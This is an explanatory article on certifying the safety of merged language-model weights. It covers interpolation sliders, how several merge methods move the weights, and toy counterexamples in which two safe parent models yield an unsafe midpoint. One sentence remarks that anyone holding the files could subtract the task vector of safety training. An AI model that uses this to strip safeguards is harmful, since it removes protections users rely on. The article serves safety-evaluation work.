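# Safety certification of merged and interpolated neural network weights

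## What is merged, and what a certificate would claim

Model merging builds a new neural network by combining the weights of existing ones, usually without further training. Weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine a network's behaviour. A typical open language model has several billion of them. If two networks share an architecture, meaning the same layers of the same sizes, every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, so anyone with both files can average each pair to make a third network. The result is often a competent model, but it may never have been tested. Safety certification of merges is the problem of working out what we can responsibly claim about such a model, especially when all the safety tests were done on the two original models.

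Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they start from random numbers and adjust them step by step so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection. These adjustments reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the right ones on some body of data. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller and more specific collection, such as medical questions with good answers. Safety training is usually fine-tuning too, with examples or rewards that favour refusing harmful requests. Because every stage changes the same numbers, safety training leaves no separate component that a later developer could keep intact while changing everything else. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning quickly weakens a model's safeguards, even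 when the person doing it has no bad intentions.

### A chat model, a medical model and a slider

Take a chat model A that its developer has safety-trained, and a medical model B, which a hospital supplier made by fine-tuning A on clinical questions. B knows more medicine than A. It may also comply with more harmful requests, for the reason just given. The supplier would like something in between, and so it interpolates:

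θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_A + α θ_B

The symbols θ_A and θ_B are the complete lists of weights for models A and B, and α, the interpolation coefficient, is a number from 0 to 1. If a weight is 0.20 in A and 0.60 in B, it becomes 0.30 at α = 0.25, and the same rule applies to the billions of other weights. As α increases from 0 to 1, the formula gives a straight line of models between the endpoints, A (α = 0) and B (α = 1). The supplier lets each user choose α with a slider in its product.

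The same formula has a second form that shows more clearly what the slider does:

θ(α) = θ_A + α (θ_B − θ_A)

The bracketed difference, usually called the task vector, contains everything that medical fine-tuning changed. At α = 0.3, the user gets the chat model plus three tenths of the medical change. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a developers' report on small language models for finance and for Thai, likewise describes merging as a shared base plus a weighted sum of updates.

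The merged model's behavior may not change smoothly as the slider moves from cautious to medical. The formula mixes weights, and a network passes its input through many layers of nonlinear operations, so a model with halfway weights need not give halfway answers. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents that learn in several training stages, describes merged performance as "highly non-uniform" in the coefficients, because each capability responds differently to the size of its task vector. That remark is about skills, and whether refusals change more smoothly has to be tested, since the formula gives no reason to assume they do.

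Linear interpolation is the simplest merge. Other methods trim or re-weight the task vectors before adding them, but linear interpolation is a fair place to start because every mainstream method is linear or nearly linear in the parents' weights, according to Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), whose tool *modelDNA* infers a model's ancestry from samples of its weights.

### Why people merge, and how often

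Merging needs almost no computing power, since it is arithmetic on files. With mergekit, the main tool for merging, a user writes a configuration file, runs one command and gets a finished model and a draft of its documentation. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues reported in *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) that people had already merged thousands of models with the tool.

Merging is also attractive because it can combine the skills of several models. An ensemble can do this too, but it must run every model on each input and pool their predictions. In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) stress that a merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of its parent models.

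According to *Model Merging* (2026), merging arbitrary models is not feasible, and all of them must be fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Its experiments accordingly used 27 fine-tunes of Mistral-7B. Song and Zheng explain that two networks that start from different random numbers may do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them combines unrelated parts. Models that descend from one pretrained network keep roughly the same order. *MergeBench* (2025) cautions that a shared base may not be enough in practice, because developers sometimes change the tokeniser (the component that cuts text into units) or details of the architecture during fine-tuning. The chat model and its medical fine-tune meet the condition, provided the supplier changed neither the tokeniser nor the architecture.

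How common merged models are depends a good deal on where one looks. The largest public collection of models is Hugging Face, a hosting platform. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, worked from a snapshot of July 2025 and counted the recorded links from text-generating models to their descendants:

| Kind of link | Number |
|---|---|
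| Fine-tune | 22,928 |
| Merge | 11,594 |
| Quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits) | 10,487 |
| Adapter (a small add-on to the weights) | 97 |

Merges make up about 26% of these links. Their share of the models must be lower, because a merge has at least two parents and can have a link to each. If every merge had exactly two recorded parents, merges would be closer to 15% of the models.

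By contrast, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, looked at 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found merges considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative. The two findings are compatible, because Laufer and colleagues covered every sort of model, including those for images and speech, while people mostly merge language models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) supports this reading. It reports that merged language models are often more popular than their parents and, measured by their descendants' downloads, have on average 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings. The share of merges is higher still among models entered in competitive rankings. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 81 merges in a set of 143 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. That figure is not a reliable estimate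 for the whole platform, since people who enter a ranking have an obvious reason to use a method that can raise a score with little compute.

All these counts depend on what uploaders declare. According to the Atlas paper, fewer than 30% of models name a parent, and the platform has since grown to 2.9 million repositories as of July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. A certifier may well receive a merge that isn't labeled as one. The recipe can sometimes be recovered. For one published merge, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool estimated the mixing proportions to within 0.011 of the true values, using only samples of the weights.

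Developers also merge weights in their own releases, though often in a milder form. The base model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (August 2026) is an weighted average of the last six checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from pretraining. According to the report, the average performed better than any of the six alone. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (July 2026) reports that its developers tried several such averages, found none that was better in every respect, and kept the unmerged checkpoint. According to a title in Plushcap's *Arcee AI Blog* listing, Arcee, the company behind mergekit, announced in October 2025 that IBM Research had used the tool in developing its Granite 4.0 models. That title is a vendor's headline and does not specify what IBM merged.

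Averaging checkpoints at the end of pretraining is the easier case for safety, because safety training and testing can still follow. The hospital supplier merges models after those steps, so the only checks on the merged model before it reaches users are any tests someone chooses to run.

### Three claims

The supplier wants to tell the hospital that the product is safe. What it has to support depends on what it ships.

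If a developer fixes α at 0.3 and ships that merged model alone, it needs to claim only that this model is safe. The claim requires the same kind of evidence as it would for any other model, and an evaluator can run the ordinary tests. Test results for A and B can't replace these tests, because neither is the model in the product.

If the supplier offers three presets, at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the certificate would claim that each model on a finite list is safe. The evidence again comes from testing each model directly, but every test has some chance of passing a bad model, and those chances add up. If ten models each have a 1% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 10%. A longer list therefore requires stricter tests of each model.

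If users can set the slider to any value, the certificate must claim that every model on the path is safe. Testing alone cannot establish this, because there are untested values of α between any two tested ones. (Computers store weights with limited precision, so the number of distinct models on the path is finite, but it is far too large to test them all.) The supplier also needs further support for the claim, such as an argument that limits how much behaviour can change between neighbouring values of α, or a mathematical proof that covers the whole path at once. Showing that the models are safe on average is not enough either, because a user can search for the least cautious setting.

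The path claim implies the claim about any list of models on the path, and a list claim implies the claim about each model on it. The reverse does not hold, though it is easy to assume. An evaluator who tests α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and finds nothing wrong has good evidence for the claim about those five models. Summarizing that result as "safe at all settings" makes the path claim, which the five tests do not establish. A supplier who can't support the path claim can easily replace the slider with presets, which need only a list claim.

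### Evaluation, statistical guarantee, proof

People use "tested", "guaranteed" and "proved" rather loosely about models, and the differences matter for a certificate.

An evaluation measures how a model behaves on the requests tested. Suppose an evaluator sends 500 harmful requests to the merge at α = 0.3 and the model complies with none. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which it complies, is 0%. If the evaluator picked the requests by hand, this result supports no precise claim about other requests. A bad result would be more conclusive, since a single compliance would refute the claim that the model never complies.

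A statistical guarantee extends the measurement to requests that nobody sent. It requires the evaluator to have drawn the 500 requests at random from a defined population. If the model complies with none of them, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that it would comply with no more than about 0.6% of that population, because a model with a higher rate would comply with none of the 500 less than 5% of the time.

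A proof works from the weights themselves and can cover models that nobody ran. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give a definition that suits merging well, although they wrote it for fine-tuning. They look for a connected region T of weights, containing the current model, such that

for every θ′ in T: E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ

The function φ scores some unwanted behaviour of the model with weights θ′ on an input x with correct label y, and lower scores are better. E is the average over the population of inputs, and δ is the highest average that the certifier will accept. If the whole path from A to B lay inside such a region, the supplier's path claim would hold.

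The words "for every" in this definition apply to the weights, while the inputs are averaged. Nobody has the whole population of inputs, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate the average from a finite sample and accept a small probability of failure. Their guarantee is thus proven over the weights and statistical over the inputs. In their experiments, φ is one minus the accuracy on a classification task, such as recognising hate speech. A property like "this chat model will not help anyone poison a patient" is very different, and is hard even to write down as a function.

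### The parts of a certificate

A certificate, then, is a claim with its terms filled in. For the medical merge it might run as follows:

> For every α from 0 to 0.4, the merge of chat model A with medical model B complies with at most 2% of requests drawn from population P of harmful requests. The procedure behind this certificate issues a false certificate at most 5% of the time.

The property is a compliance rate of at most 2%, as scored by a named grader; "safe" on its own is not a property. A model that refuses to tell a nurse which dose of paracetamol is lethal does well on refusals but badly on usefulness, because the question is legitimate. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues deliberately leave performance on the new task out of their definition, so an update that changes nothing always passes if the original model does. Similarly, the supplier could get a flawless certificate by locking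 the slider at 0. The hospital would still need separate evidence that the merge is good at medicine.

P is the set of inputs. If P consists of single requests in English, the certificate does not cover a long conversation in Thai or a request that an attacker has carefully worded.

The set of weights is the stretch of the path from α = 0 to α = 0.4, for two particular files. Quantising the merged model afterwards, as people often do, moves it slightly off that stretch, so the certificate no longer strictly applies. Every model in the set must also meet the limit. If A complies with 3% of the requests, no certificate with a 2% limit can include α = 0, and if B does, none can include α = 1. Two fairly quick endpoint tests can therefore rule out a claim about the path before anyone spends effort on it.

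The 5% error probability is the chance that an unlucky sample of test requests leads the procedure to certify a model, or a set of models, that is over the 2% limit. It is separate from the limit itself, which is how often the model may misbehave. A model exactly at the limit would comply with about 200 of every 10,000 harmful requests from P, and the certificate would still be true. Without a random sample, the certifier has no error probability to report, and an honest one publishes the evaluation result instead of issuing a certificate.

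Safety tests on the two original models fit the same form. They can have a clear property, a well-chosen population of requests and a small error probability, but their set of weights is only {A, B}. A user who moves the slider to 0.3 runs a model outside that set, and the test results would extend to it only given some further fact about the weights between A and B.

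## How each merging method moves the weights

An argument about the models between A and B applies to a merged model only if that model lies between them. Often it doesn't, because several popular methods produce weights off the straight line between A and B, and some produce weights larger than those of either parent. A certifier can check this from the merge recipe, without running any tests.

Four weights are enough to show it. In the hospital example, the supplier made B by fine-tuning A. More commonly, A and B are both fine-tunes of a third model, the base, and many methods use the base's weights as well. Let the base weights all be 0, so that each model's weights equal its task vector, and let

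A = (0.9, −0.1, 0.4, 0.05)

B = (0.5, 0.6, −0.6, 0.02)

The main methods then give these results:

| Method | Setting | Merged weights | On the line between A and B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear average | α = 0.5 | (0.7, 0.25, −0.1, 0.035) | Yes |
| Task arithmetic | λ = 1 | (1.4, 0.5, −0.2, 0.07) | No |
| SLERP | α = 0.5 | (0.92, 0.33, −0.13, 0.046) | No |
| TIES | keep the largest half, λ = 1 | (0.9, 0.6, −0.6, 0) | No |
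| DARE, one random draw | drop rate 0.9 | (9.0, 0, 0, 0) | No |

### Averages and soups

Linear averaging is the easy case because, for every α from 0 to 1, the merged model lies on the line segment between the two parent models. Each merged weight therefore lies between the two corresponding parent weights.

This holds only if one α applies to the whole network, and some recipes use a different coefficient for each layer. If the first two weights formed a layer with α = 0 and the last two a layer with α = 1, the merge would be (0.9, −0.1, −0.6, 0.02). Every weight is still within the parents' range, but no single α produces this model. Layer-by-layer recipes can reach points throughout a box in which each weight varies independently between its values in A and B. The line from A to B is one diagonal of that box, so a proof or sweep along it leaves most of the box uncovered.

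A merge can also mix methods without the user intending it. According to mergekit's documentation, if the user sets the tokeniser option, the tool merges the embeddings (the tables that link pieces of text to numbers) linearly by default, whatever method the user chose for the other weights.

A model soup is an average of several fine-tunes of one base. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, describe two main recipes. The uniform soup gives all k models the same share:

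θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_k) / k

The greedy soup starts with the model that is most accurate on held-out data, then tries the others in descending order of accuracy, keeping each one only if it does not make the averaged model less accurate. With 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an image model, the best single model classified 80.38% of ImageNet images correctly, the uniform soup 79.97% and the greedy soup 81.03%. The greedy procedure checks only accuracy, so if applied to chat models, it could keep a model that makes the average comply with more harmful requests.

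With three parents, the possible averages fill a triangle with the parents at its corners. Four parents give a tetrahedron, and more give its higher-dimensional equivalents. The edges of the triangle are the two-model merges, so testing all three edges leaves the inside untested. Wortsman and colleagues mapped the error over the plane through a base model and two of its fine-tunes, and found that the most accurate model was none of the three and often lay between the fine-tunes. Merging can therefore improve accuracy, but the results at the corners do not determine the results inside.

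Testing the region on a grid soon becomes impractical as the number of parents grows. If each parent's share varies in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible averages of two parents, 66 of three, 286 of four and 352,716 of twelve. A developer who has settled on one soup would do better to certify only that soup.

### Task arithmetic and coefficients outside 0 to 1

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, add up the task vectors, scale the sum and add it to the base:

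θ = θ_base + λ (τ_A + τ_B)

Here τ_A and τ_B are the task vectors, and λ is a scaling factor that the developer usually picks by testing on held-out data. At λ = 0.5 the result is the average of A and B. At λ = 1 it is (1.4, 0.5, −0.2, 0.07), and the first weight is larger than in either parent. If each task vector has its own coefficient, the merged model is on the line through A and B only when the coefficients sum to 1. Otherwise it is elsewhere on the plane through the base, A and B.

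In the hospital example, the chat model A is the base, so τ_A is zero and task arithmetic is the same as linear interpolation with α = λ. The merged weights can therefore lie on or off the line between the two models, depending on which model the developer chooses as the base.

Plain averaging can also move the weights off the line between the parents if the coefficients don't sum to 1. PaddlePaddle, an AI toolkit, lists normalising the coefficients to sum to 1 as an option in its linear merge. Without normalisation, coefficients of 0.8 and 0.8 would multiply every weight the parents share by 1.6, including those inherited from the base.

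A user can also set α below 0 or above 1. At α = 1.5 the interpolation formula gives (0.3, 0.95, −1.1, 0.005), and at α = −0.5 it gives (1.1, −0.45, 0.9, 0.065). Some people do this deliberately. For example, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the task vector from the base model then cut the share to 0.8%. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly it predicts that text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

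The base is α = 0, the toxic model is α = 1, and the improved model has a negative α. The improved model's rate of toxic output lies outside the range set by the endpoints. Subtracting a task vector made the model better here, but anyone with the files could just as easily subtract the task vector of safety training. A certificate for α from 0 to 1 does not cover values below 0 or above 1, so the product should reject them.

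As a control in the same experiment, Ilharco and colleagues added a random vector that matched the task vector's size in each layer, and the share of toxic outputs stayed at 4.8%. Changes of the same size therefore had different effects depending on their direction. A supplier who argues that a merge is safe because its weights have barely moved also needs evidence about the direction of the change.

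### SLERP: an arc instead of a line

Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, follows an arc between the two models. It first finds the angle Ω between the two lists of weights, treated as vectors, and then combines them:

θ(α) = [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_A + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θ_B

In the example, the angle between A and B is about 81°, and at α = 0.5 both coefficients are 0.658. They sum to 1.316, so the merge is off the line through A and B, and its first weight, 0.92, is slightly above A's 0.9. SLERP is meant to preserve length, because averaging two vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter one. A and B are each about 0.99 long, and so is the SLERP merge, but their plain average is only 0.75 long.

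How much this matters depends on which vectors the tool uses. If it uses the complete weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base, the vectors usually point in almost the same direction, because the shared base makes up most of each one. One widely copied piece of code switches to linear interpolation when the cosine of the angle between the vectors exceeds 0.9995. At that cosine, the vector at the midpoint of the arc is about 0.01% longer than the vector at the midpoint of the line. Test results for merges on the line would probably also hold for merges on the arc, but a mathematical proof would still have to account for the difference.

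Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks, by contrast, are typically close to perpendicular. For two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the midpoint of the arc is 41% farther from the origin than the midpoint of the line. *NEXS Multi-SLERP Merges*, the documentation for four published merges, describes a tool that averages the task vectors spherically and adds the result to the base. The tool also handles more than two parents, which ordinary SLERP can't. A certifier therefore can't tell from the label "SLERP" whether a merged model is practically on the line or well away from it.

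Goddard and colleagues take SLERP's success as a sign that the arc often has a lower loss barrier than the line. If they are right, models along the arc can behave differently from models along the line, even between the same two endpoints, so a sweep along one path is weak evidence about the other.

### TIES and its jumps

In the plain average, A's third weight of 0.4 and B's of −0.6 largely cancel, leaving −0.1. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed a method to avoid this. The name stands for "trim, elect sign and merge", and it works as follows:

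1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest entries and set the others to zero. Keeping half gives (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0) for A and (0, 0.6, −0.6, 0) for B.
2. Elect: for each weight, add the trimmed entries and take the sign of the sum. The sums are 0.9, 0.6, −0.2 and 0, so the signs are plus, plus, minus and none.
3. Merge: for each weight, average only the entries with the elected sign. This gives (0.9, 0.6, −0.6, 0).
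4. Scale: multiply by λ and add the result to the base.

The first merged weight comes from A and the next two come from B, so no single α could produce the model. The last weight is 0, the base's value, while the parents have 0.05 and 0.02, so the merge is outside even the box between A and B. The region to certify must include the base, so here the last weight must range from 0 to 0.05. If λ is above 1, the merge can fall outside this larger box too.

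The default recipe of Yadav and colleagues keeps the largest 20% of the changes in each task vector, so merging two models returns at least 60% of the weights to the base model's values. They found that models trimmed to the top 20% did about as well on their eleven tasks as they did before trimming. It is unknown whether trimming also preserves refusals, since safety training could depend on many small changes that trimming removes.

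Trimming and sign election also make the result jump. Suppose the supplier builds a slider for TIES by weighting A's trimmed task vector by 1 − α and B's by α, both in the election and in the average. For the third weight the election then depends on the sign of

0.4 (1 − α) − 0.6 α = 0.4 − α

Between α = 0.39 and α = 0.41, the sign flips from plus to minus and the merged weight jumps from 0.4 to −0.6. Linear interpolation would have changed this weight by 0.02 over the same step. The other three weights stay constant while α is strictly between 0 and 1, so every setting in that range gives one of only two models. At α = 0 the user gets the trimmed version of A, (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0), which isn't the model that the evaluator tested.

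Changing how much to trim has a similar effect. If the supplier keeps three quarters of each task vector instead of half, B's 0.5 is no longer trimmed, and the first merged weight jumps from 0.9 to 0.7.

*SimMerge (2026)*, a study of how to choose a merging method, writes a TIES-style rule as a list of cases. If two weights have the same sign and at least one exceeds a threshold, the rule interpolates between them. If the signs conflict, it takes the larger weight if that weight exceeds the threshold. In all other cases the result is 0. The result can jump where a weight crosses from one case into another. This version merges the full weights rather than task vectors, so small weights become 0 instead of returning to the base model's value. Two developers who both report a TIES merge may therefore have used quite different formulas.

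In a real network, a small change in a TIES setting pushes only some of the weights across a boundary, so the merged model may well behave almost as before. But the size of that change puts no useful limit on how much the weights change, and changes of sign can hurt performance. Performance fell steadily as Yadav and colleagues raised the probability of reversing the signs of the largest 20% or 30% of entries, while reversing the signs of all the smaller entries made little difference. A sensible approach is to certify a list of TIES settings, treating each as a separate model.

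### DARE: random deletion

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) introduces DARE (drop and rescale), which deletes most of each task vector at random before merging. DARE sets each entry to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). Another method, such as task arithmetic or TIES, then merges the resulting vectors. At p = 0.9, a remaining entry of 0.9 becomes 9.0, ten times the change that fine-tuning made. A box that covers every possible draw must therefore extend, for each weight, from the base model's value to that value plus ten times the fine-tuning change.

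The rescaling makes the method right on average. An entry δ survives with probability 1 − p and then equals δ/(1 − p), so its expected value is still δ. Yu and colleagues use this to show that the expected output of a linear layer stays the same, in what they call a rough proof. It concerns the average over many random draws, whereas a developer ships one draw. For an output that sums the contributions δ_j x_j, where x_j is the input to weight j, the variance between draws is

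p/(1 − p) × Σ (δ_j x_j)²

At p = 0.9 the factor in front is 9. The errors largely cancel if the sum has thousands of small terms, but a few large terms can prevent this. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that DARE worked on fine-tuned models whose weights had mostly changed by no more than 0.002, often with 90% of those changes deleted, and that larger models tolerated higher drop rates. DARE stopped working when further pretraining had produced changes of around 0.03.

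Although DARE deletes weight changes, it typically increases the model's distance from the base by a factor of √(1/(1 − p)), or about 3.2 at p = 0.9. So a model can move three times as far as the original fine-tune and still score about the same on Yu and colleagues' tests of instruction-following, mathematics and code, none of which measures refusals.

A certificate for a DARE merge should identify the finished file, because running the same recipe with a new random seed produces different weights that nobody has tested.

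### Which merges keep their skills

Developers mostly choose a merging method for the skills it preserves, so capability comparisons show which merges a certifier is likely to meet. The complicated methods did better in early comparisons. In one 2023 experiment by Yadav and colleagues, which merged models for eight image-classification tasks without held-out data for tuning, TIES scored 72.4%, plain averaging 65.8% and task arithmetic 60.4%. TIES has done less well in newer comparisons on language models.

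Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, merged the general chat version of Qwen2.5 7B with its mathematics and coding versions. SLERP did best, followed by linear averaging and task arithmetic. TIES and a combination of DARE and TIES came last and were often worse than both parents. Most merges scored between their parents, but on a set of hard mathematics problems they scored below both, so even for an ordinary skill, the parents' scores did not reliably set a range for the merged model's score.

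In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took four base models from one family, each with twelve public fine-tunes. They merged between two and twelve fine-tunes at a time and ran sixteen standard benchmarks. They deliberately used fine-tunes with overlapping or conflicting aims, as a developer might find them online. The table gives the share of merges that beat the base model and, after the slash, the mean relative change in accuracy. Iso-C, a newer method, adds the task vectors and then evens out the strength of the sum's main directions in each layer.

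| Models merged | Task arithmetic | TIES | Iso-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% / −0.02 | 78% / +0.11 | 33% / −0.47 |
| 4 | 88% / +0.50 | 85% / +0.14 | 30% / −1.23 |
| 6 | 100% / +0.74 | 87% / +0.18 | 12% / −1.97 |
| 12 | 100% / +1.02 | 75% / +0.13 | 0% / −5.36 |

When a supplier merges two fine-tuned parents with task arithmetic, the result beats the base model about half the time. This is better than picking a fine-tune at random, since only 25% of them beat their own base. Task arithmetic improves steadily with more parents, though the gains remain small. Iso-C gets worse, and Hitit and colleagues link this to its merges being much further from the base than those of task arithmetic.

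For the TIES column, Hitit and colleagues set λ to 0.1 after preliminary tests. Their formula also divides by the number of all merged models, whereas the original divides only by the number that agree on the sign. In the four-weight example, with half of each task vector kept, this would give (0.045, 0.03, −0.03, 0), a twentieth of the original TIES result. Such a merge is unlikely to differ much from the base. The column is therefore good evidence about TIES merges that change the weights only slightly, but rather poor evidence about the method at full strength.

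By contrast, task arithmetic in this study adds every task vector in full, so the coefficients in a merge of twelve models sum to 12. As in the λ = 1 row of the four-weight example, this generally puts the merge outside the region between the parents. Task arithmetic had the best record for capability, but a certificate for that region would generally not cover the models it produced.

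## When safe endpoints do and do not settle what lies between

Some merges lie on the straight line between A and B. Safe endpoints do not generally guarantee that every model between them is safe, and there are counterexamples with only two or four weights. Safe endpoints are enough given some extra knowledge about the two models, for example that they differ only in their last layer, or that their outputs change almost linearly as α goes from 0 to 1.

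### A pump that overdoses in the middle

Take a network with one hidden unit and two weights:

f(x) = w₂ · relu(w₁ · x)

The function relu, one of the simplest nonlinear operations that networks apply between layers, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose a network receives a prescribed infusion rate x and sets a pump's rate, which must never exceed 1.2 times the prescribed rate.

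Model A has the weights (2, 0.5) and model B has (0.5, 2). A doubles the rate and then halves it, while B halves it and then doubles it, so both deliver exactly x. The model at α has the weights 2 − 1.5α and 0.5 + 1.5α, and it multiplies the rate by

(2 − 1.5α)(0.5 + 1.5α) = 1 + 2.25 α(1 − α)

At α = 0.5, both weights are 1.25 and the pump delivers 1.5625 times the prescribed dose. The dose exceeds the limit of 1.2 for every α from about 0.10 to 0.90. More testing of the endpoints would not reveal this, because A and B both give the correct output on every possible input.

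The weights 2 and 0.5 are a mild case. If one layer of B is m times the corresponding layer of A, and the next layer is A's divided by m, the midpoint's output is (1 + m)²/(4m) times A's. This factor is 1.56 for m = 4, about 3 for m = 10 and about 25.5 for m = 100.

Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, proved this for networks of any depth. They assume that the operation between the last two layers scales with its input, as relu does, that the correct outputs are not all zero, and that some setting of the weights reaches zero loss. Then, for any number b, there are two zero-loss settings with a point on the straight line between them where the loss exceeds b. They also trained a five-layer network, made a second copy by rescaling its last two layers, and found that the loss at the midpoint kept growing as they increased the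 scaling factor m.

A curve along which the loss stays at zero also connects the two models in the theorem. For the pump, this curve is w₁ · w₂ = 1, running from (2, 0.5) through (1, 1) to (0.5, 2). Every model on the curve delivers the right dose, but the straight line between the two models meets the curve only at its endpoints.

Zhao and colleagues prove that limiting the size of the weights limits the error for pairs related by this kind of rescaling. If no weight of the pump's network may exceed 2, the factor cannot exceed 1.5625 anywhere between two correct models, so A and B are the worst pair. With a limit of 10, the worst factor is 25.5. A developer could therefore bound this error by checking the weights, but the bound may be too large to be useful.

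Language models can be rescaled in the same way. Their attention layers, which determine how much each piece of text draws on earlier ones, multiply two weight matrices called queries and keys, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. If A and B were the same model rescaled in opposite directions, as in the pump, the midpoint's attention scores would be 1.5625 times too large, and the model would concentrate too heavily on the text it already weighted most.

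### The same units in a different order

Rescaling isn't needed to get a bad midpoint. The network

g(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x)

has two hidden units and computes |x|, the size of x without its sign. Let x be a patient's temperature minus 37 °C, and let an alarm sound when the output exceeds 2. Model A has the hidden weights (1, −1). Model B is the same network with its two hidden units swapped, so its hidden weights are (−1, 1), and it computes |x| as well.

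The hidden weights at α are 1 − 2α and −(1 − 2α), so the output is |1 − 2α| · |x|. At α = 0.25 the output is half what it should be, and the alarm doesn't sound until the patient's temperature is 4 degrees off. At α = 0.5 both hidden weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every temperature and the alarm never sounds.

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) describes the general symmetry, which is that reordering a layer's outputs and compensating in the next layer doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, so two separately trained networks are unlikely to have the same one. In the alarm example, reordering B's units to match A's before merging (permutation alignment) removes the problem completely. In larger networks, alignment can leave part of the problem. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*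 (2026) cites earlier work in which the activity inside merged networks still varied too little after alignment, a milder version of the silent alarm.

Trained networks can fail just as badly. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied transformers, the architecture behind language models, that had learned a number theory task to about 99% accuracy. It interpolated between 1,225 pairs of these models at 21 evenly spaced values of α, without aligning their units. Accuracy dropped on every line, so certifying any of them from its endpoints would have been wrong. The lowest accuracy on the line was 82% for the best pair, 11% for the worst and about 44% on average. The paper attributes such large drops to the architecture's symmetries, since the models behaved almost identically.

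### When only the last layer differs

A classifier usually ends with a linear layer that gives each possible answer a score and then picks the answer with the highest one. Language models choose the next piece of text in much the same way. If A and B share all their weights except those of this last layer, the layer receives the same numbers from both, and each score is

s(α) = (1 − α) s_A + α s_B

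Here s_A and s_B are the scores that A and B give to the same answer. If refusing a request has the highest score in both models, it has the highest score at every α, because its lead over any other answer is a weighted average of two positive leads. Testing the two endpoints on that request is therefore enough to cover every α.

The argument requires A and B to choose the same answer, and two safe answers need not be the same. Suppose a user asks for a lethal dose and the model chooses among three replies:

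| Reply | Score in A | Score at α = 0.5 | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Refer the user to a pharmacist | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Give the dose | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A refuses and B refers the user to a pharmacist, so both pass. But every model with α between 1/3 and 2/3, including the one halfway between them, gives the dose. That dangerous reply scores 2 in every model. Each safe reply scores higher than 2 in one parent, but both score below 2 in this range.

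A certifier who had recorded the scores could have calculated this range by hand. An unsafe reply can never win on the path if a single safe reply outscores it at both endpoints. No safe reply in the table does, because refusing scores lower than the dangerous reply in B, and the pharmacist reply scores lower than it in A. A test report that records only "safe" or "unsafe" omits the scores needed for this check.

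Language models often draw a reply at random instead of taking the highest-scoring one, with each reply's probability proportional to e raised to its score. The dangerous reply then has a probability of 26% at both endpoints and 45% at the midpoint. When only the last layer differs, the probability of any single reply cannot fall below the lower of its two endpoint values, because its logarithm is concave in α. If the reply that refuses has a probability of at least 99% in both models, it has at least 99% everywhere between them. This bound does not apply to the combined probability of a group of safe replies, which in the table falls from 74% at the endpoints to 55% at the midpoint.

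The failure can't be detected from the loss either. If refusing counts as the correct reply, the usual loss (minus the logarithm of the probability of refusing) is 0.35 in A, 3.35 in B and 1.29 at the midpoint. The merge gives out the dose even though there is no loss barrier on this request, since the midpoint loss is well below the endpoints' average of 1.85.

Third answers also occur in trained networks. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of independently trained image classifiers after aligning their units. In networks sixteen times the standard width, moving a small step from A towards B (α = 0.1) raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. The merged model corrected about 60 of A's errors on the 10,000 test images, but misclassified about 40 images that A had got right. For roughly 30 of those 40, it gave an answer that neither A nor B had given. These networks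 differ in every layer, so the simple formula for the scores does not apply to them, but the outcome is the same as in the table.

Kiss and colleagues found that when the merged model departed from A's answer, it switched to A's second choice 93% of the time. This suggests that a certifier could start with requests on which an unsafe reply is a close second at an endpoint. The result comes from networks with ten possible answers and from merges close to A, and the pattern may well be weaker for language models or near the midpoint.

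For a language model, the last-layer case covers only the choice of the next piece of text after a fixed beginning. Once two models choose different pieces, they continue from different texts and their scores are no longer comparable. Some language models also use the same table of weights to read text and to score it, so fine-tuning the last layer changes the first. The case fits best when a developer freezes a network and retrains only a final classifier, as with some content filters.

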